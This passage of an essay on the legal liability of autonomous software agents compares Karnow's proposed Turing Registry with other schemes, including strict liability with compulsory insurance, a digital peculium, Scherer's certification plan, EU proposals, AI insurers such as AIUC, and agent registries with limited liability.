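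Most of the Registry's questions are better than the formula, because they concern access, supervision and the ability to stop the agent. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) proposes premiums that depend on safety standards and certification, and compares them to the discounts car insurers give for safe driving. Such premiums could also improve on Karnow's all-or-nothing view of global controls. Developers would adopt a minimum distance between aircraft if the savings on premiums outweighed the loss in performance, and they could reject limits that made Alef useless.

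### Strict liability with compulsory insurance

A legislature could get much the same result without a registry by making companies strictly liable for harm their agents cause and requiring them to insure against it. Lior (2022), who discusses the Turing Registry as one of several insurance proposals, prefers to extend existing insurance to AI. She argues that strict liability would be the best way to give insurers influence over businesses, though she does not support a comprehensive insurance mandate. Strict liability would be less attractive without insurance. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn that the exposure would deter companies from using agents if they had no practical way to insure against it or otherwise manage it.

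This alternative works at least as well as the Registry for the five hotel floors. The hotel knows whose name the agent booked under, so it can find the responsible company and claim on its policy. The residents whose electricity Alef took would be better off than under the Registry if the law covered this kind of loss, because they could claim even if nobody had certified anything.

The Registry does better than strict liability when agents from many strangers scramble a database together. Under strict liability, the airline must still connect the damage to a particular company, whereas the Registry pays if any of its agents was involved. Compulsory insurance could fill this gap with a common fund for untraceable harm, like the one British motor insurers use to compensate victims of hit-and-run drivers.

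Karnow expected the Turing Registry to have competitors, which leaves a similar gap in his scheme. If agents from three registries scramble the same database, each registry can say the others should pay. The registries would have to agree in advance how to divide such losses, perhaps in proportion to the premiums each had collected.

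## What later scholars and insurers made of the proposal

Nobody has built the Turing Registry as Karnow described it. A few later scholars discuss it by name, at first mainly in arguments over whether software should have its own legal status. Others have proposed similar combinations of certification, registration and insurance. Since 2025, at least one company has sold a policy that depends on an audit of the agent.

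### Making the agent liable

*Bridging the Accountability Gap* (Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle, 2010) reviews almost two decades of writing on whether the law should treat software agents as persons. It discusses Karnow under the heading "Accountability: Towards Full Personhood?", alongside Gunther Teubner and Andreas Matthias, who both argued that the law could give some machines legal duties.

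The heading suits Teubner and Matthias better than Karnow. In the 1996 article, Karnow noted that his framework for electronic personalities, set out in *The Encrypted Self* (1994), did not solve the problem of causation. He introduced the Registry as "not a new legal model, but a technological mechanism".

The text under the heading is fairer to Karnow. Koops and colleagues describe the Registry as a technological solution that would replace liability, and their conclusion separates him from the supporters of personhood. They object that it is "not altogether clear" how the Registry would identify a polymorphic agent in a network with unstable boundaries, but they do not mention the tagged messages with which Karnow tried to solve this problem. They also write as if the insurance belonged to "the relevant agent", although the Registry would not have to find out which agent that was.

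Their own plan comes in stages. They thought courts could handle the agents of 2010 by treating the program as its owner's tool. If agents became too risky for that, legislatures could impose strict liability and create a public register. The register might help a customer identify the person behind an agent, or let victims claim on insurance when a registered agent "goes haywire". They compare the insurance version to victim funds, which suit moderate losses that fall on many people and are hard to trace to anyone. The insurance version is very nearly the Turing Registry, so their position is closer to Karnow's than their criticism suggests. They would reserve full personhood for machines that became self-conscious.

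They also consider making an agent liable for its own debts, perhaps paid from a small commission on each transaction. Steffen Wettig and Eberhard Zehendner, who cite both of Karnow's articles, had already worked out a version of this for German contract law in 2003 and 2004. They found that an agent did not fit the existing categories. It cannot be a representative, because a program is not a legal subject. It is more than a messenger, who only conveys someone else's words, because it may settle the terms itself. It also differs from a child with limited capacity, who makes contracts on his own behalf, because it makes them for its owner.

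Wettig and Zehendner proposed a new category, the electronic person. A company would enter its agent in a public register, which would state what the agent was allowed to do and the limit of its liability. Customers would not need to trace the agent's owner to check whether the agent was able to pay. Owners could still use unregistered agents, but would be responsible for everything those agents did.

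Pagallo (2018) argues in *Vital, Sophia, and Co* that the law can provide these benefits without creating a new kind of legal person. His model is the Roman *peculium*, money or property that the head of a household granted to a slave. The slave could trade with it, and the master's liability was usually limited to its value. Although Roman law did not regard the slave as a person, his trading partners could make claims against the *peculium*. In a digital *peculium*, the owner of an agent would set aside a fund to cover the agent's debts.

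In earlier work, Pagallo named Karnow among the scholars who would register robots just like corporations. This is misleading, because the Registry would inspect and insure agents, not give them corporate status or property.

A *peculium* works much better for contracts than for accidents. A hotel can look up the size of an agent's fund and refuse any booking that exceeds it. People under a falling aircraft cannot check the fund or refuse the risk, and a limit on liability leaves them to bear any loss above it. Pagallo accepts that harm to strangers needs other rules, including strict liability.

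Separate funds also tie up a great deal of money. If each of the 10,000 agents in the earlier invented example needed a fund large enough to pay for its own $200,000 loss, the owners would have to set aside

10,000 × $200,000 = $2 billion.

The Registry could pay for twenty losses in a year with $4 million, because it pools the money and most agents cause no loss. Separate funds would do better only in a disaster, such as a shared flaw that made 2,000 agents fail at once. That would bankrupt the Registry, but the agents' separate funds would cover the damage.

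### Whether insurance can replace liability

Lior puts the Turing Registry first on her list of existing suggestions for insuring AI, followed by in-house insurance, a national fund for self-driving cars and a compensation fund that the European Parliament had suggested. She favors adapting existing policies instead, arguing that regulators and insurers do not know enough to design a new system, and that by the time they did, AI would be in use everywhere.

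She also expects AI mostly to take over work that existing insurance covers. One of her examples of possible harm is a robotic security guard that runs over a toddler. A shopping centre that employs human guards probably has a policy for injuries to visitors, and its insurer could adjust that policy to cover the robot without anyone needing to found a registry.

Lior's best example is Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which extended ordinary motor insurance to self-driving cars. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to wait while the insurer and others argue about fault. Karnow's Registry could have used the same arrangement, since it would otherwise be paying for other people's bad maintenance.

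The British system, however, depends on cars having a number plate, a known keeper and an insurance policy that the law already requires. A travel agent program that runs across other companies' systems has none of these, although a digital signature on its messages could help identify it, as a number plate identifies a car.

Lior's plan to use liability insurance still depends on liability rules, as she points out, because a business that does not expect to be sued has little reason to buy such insurance. If Karnow was right that courts would let everyone off, the policies she wants to adapt would cost little and pay victims nothing. Her plan therefore works best under strict liability. The Registry does not depend on the threat of lawsuits, because developers would pay its premiums to have their agents admitted to the airlines' systems.

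Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, keeps tort law and uses it to push developers toward certification. Under his proposal, a public agency would certify AI systems as safe. The makers and sellers of a certified system would face only limited liability, so a victim would normally have to prove negligence. The makers and sellers of an uncertified system would be strictly liable, and the victim could collect full damages from any one of them.

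Scherer's scheme would be easier to start than Karnow's, because developers would want the certificate even if no airline asked for it. But if a certified Alef crashed a plane even though its designers had taken reasonable care, the passengers' families would recover nothing, whereas they would recover everything if Alef were uncertified. It would be better to give developers the same protection and have the certifier pay the families.

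In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution that resembles Karnow's proposal but does not mention him. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for some categories of robots, with a compensation fund for damage the insurance did not cover. Contributing to the fund might limit the liability of manufacturers and owners. Each robot would have a number in a European register, so that anyone dealing with it could look up the fund and its limits.

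Most of the attention went to another proposal on the Parliament's list, to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" who would pay for the damage they caused. Pagallo complains that it is unclear whether the Parliament meant full personhood or only responsibility for contracts. The insurance and the fund did not depend on which it meant. Neither has become a general rule for AI in the European Union, whose revised Product Liability Directive instead makes it easier to sue manufacturers.

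### Whether insurers will take the risk

Karnow assumed that somebody would want to sell this insurance, but many insurers have recently been trying to avoid covering AI. Most older business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover harm from it by default, which insurers call silent coverage. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes how insurers are now removing this coverage. W. R. Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion, and insurers are adding aggressive exclusions to the policies that protect company directors and limits on AI claims to media liability policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Berkshire Hathaway and Chubb had won approval to drop AI coverage.

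Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think the worry about insurability is exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect silent coverage to handle some claims and predict the growth of affirmative insurance, which expressly covers specified AI losses. Cyber insurance also began with small amounts of specialised cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also think courts should treat different kinds of AI harm separately, so that a decision about bodily injury need not decide how other losses are treated.

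The new exclusions are compatible with this prediction, since a company that loses its silent coverage has a reason to buy a policy that expressly covers AI. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Armilla launched such a policy in April 2025, Testudo started underwriting in January 2026, and a Munich Re subsidiary began selling one to small businesses that March. The Apollo ibott syndicate specifically covers failures of autonomous agents.

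The exclusions are a bigger problem for Lior's plan, because she expected insurers to adjust their existing policies to cover AI, and some have excluded it instead. A small business that doesn't read its renewal documents could lose its AI cover without noticing, and people harmed by its AI agents would then depend on the business's own money for compensation.

Abraham and Sharkey's comparison also leaves open whether insurance makes anyone safer. An insurer can profit from a risk without reducing it if the premiums are high enough. Josephine Wolff draws on the same history of computer attacks in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* and, as her title suggests, is much less hopeful about insurers as regulators.

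In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to explain why insurance sometimes reduces harm and sometimes increases it. It can increase harm through moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will pay. But it can still reduce harm if the policyholder was already taking too little care. For example, a start-up with $1 million has little financial reason to prevent a $100 million accident, since it can lose only the $1 million. An insurer that would have to pay the $100 million has a strong reason to inspect the start-up's work. Competition and overconfidence about rare disasters can also lead companies to neglect safety.

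Trout expects insurers to be most useful against catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, because the market does little to punish companies for these. But he does not expect the frontier AI industry to get this benefit without intervention. He suggests a carefully designed insurance mandate that focuses on catastrophes and encourages the industry to form a specialised insurer or a mutual owned by its policyholders. The mandate would bar a company from relying on an insurer that it alone owned, since such an insurer would have no independent money at stake.

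The Turing Registry would meet some of these conditions, since it would specialise in agents and its money would be separate from any one developer's. But Karnow suggested that registries might cap their payments for each event, which would weaken their incentive to prevent the largest accidents, where Trout thinks insurers can do the most good. If the cap were $10 million, a registry would lose no more from a $10 billion accident than from a $10 million one.

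### A certifier that pays for its mistakes

An ordinary auditor has a conflict of interest because the company it examines pays its fee and may go elsewhere next year if the auditor is too strict. When the auditor passes something dangerous, the loss falls mostly on other people. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave excellent ratings to bundles of bad mortgages for the banks selling them.

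Karnow's Registry would have more reason to be honest, because it would pay for accidents caused by the agents it approved. It would also have a reason not to be too strict, because it would lose a premium for every agent it rejected. A government inspector loses no premium by rejecting a useful product, and may prefer to reject it to avoid being blamed for an accident.

Underwriters Laboratories is the usual precedent. The electrical engineer William Merrill opened it in Chicago in 1894, with money from fire insurers, to test whether electrical equipment was likely to start fires. Electric light was new, and insurers were paying for the buildings it burned down. The laboratory's mark became common on American appliances, although the law generally did not require manufacturers to get it.

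But the sponsors of Underwriters Laboratories, rather than the laboratory itself, paid for the fires, and they needed accurate tests to set their premiums. So the precedent supports a weaker idea than Karnow's design, that people who pay for losses will fund good testing. Fires were also much easier to learn from. An insurer could see which kind of wiring had burned, and the same wiring in the next building would not have changed, whereas an agent may have changed since it was tested.

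The closest thing to the Turing Registry on the market comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which began operating publicly in July 2025. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, includes requirements for security, safety and reliability. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* lists AIUC's $50 million liability cover as tied to an audit against the standard. As in Karnow's scheme, someone examines the agent, and the result affects the insurance.

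Unlike the Registry, whose payments would not depend on legal responsibility, AIUC sells liability cover, which normally pays only if the policyholder is legally responsible. This difference affects the certifier's honesty as well as the victim's compensation. If agents scramble an airline's database and the airline cannot prove whose fault it was, a liability insurer loses nothing, even if it approved a dangerous agent. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to look for defects that lead to successful lawsuits, but much less reason to look for the untraceable group failures that worried Karnow.

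Even a successful lawsuit may not cost the certifier anything. Armilla, Testudo and Vouch are managing general agents, firms that choose and price risks for insurers who supply the money. Armilla works with Chaucer and Axis Capital. Such a firm could earn its commission on a bad policy and leave the loss to its partner, unless their contract makes it share the loss. The partner will presumably notice, but perhaps not for years, because large claims are rare and lawsuits are slow. The argument for a certifier that pays applies only to the extent that the people who approve the AI agents lose money when they are wrong.

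### Registration in exchange for limited liability

Two proposals from 2026 return to the idea of a public register. *How to Count AIs* would place agents inside a new kind of company, the A-corp, and create a national registry of A-corps. The registry would record each A-corp's owners and public keys, so that anyone dealing with one of its agents could check the agent's signature in milliseconds.

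This is a stronger form of identification than Karnow's mark because it leads to an owner. But it does not by itself provide any money, and an A-corp with no money would be of little use to a victim.

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, deals more directly with how claims would be paid. He sees the difficulty of holding agents accountable as part of a wider problem of visibility, which commerce has previously addressed with company registers, securities identifiers and business numbers. His scheme has three tiers of registration based on risk. Owners of agents in the highest tier would have to post a bond, a sum put up in advance to meet claims. Owners who registered would get limited liability in return, which courts could remove if somebody abused it.

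Limited liability gives owners a reason to join that Karnow's Registry lacked, but it has the same drawback as the *peculium*. Once the bond runs out, the victims bear the remaining loss unless they can persuade a court to lift the limit. That would require the court to ask who had behaved badly, which Karnow wanted to avoid. Blycha and colleagues add that Werbach's scheme responds only after an agent has departed from its registered purpose. Karnow's compensation also came only afterwards, though his Registry would have examined the agent first.

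Through registration, the airline could learn who owned each of the agents in its database, but not which agent had done the damage. Werbach's bonds could cover this case if the rules let a victim draw a small share from the bond of every registered agent that was present. But each owner would then be paying for accidents caused by strangers' agents, and a shared premium like the one Karnow proposed would do this more cheaply.
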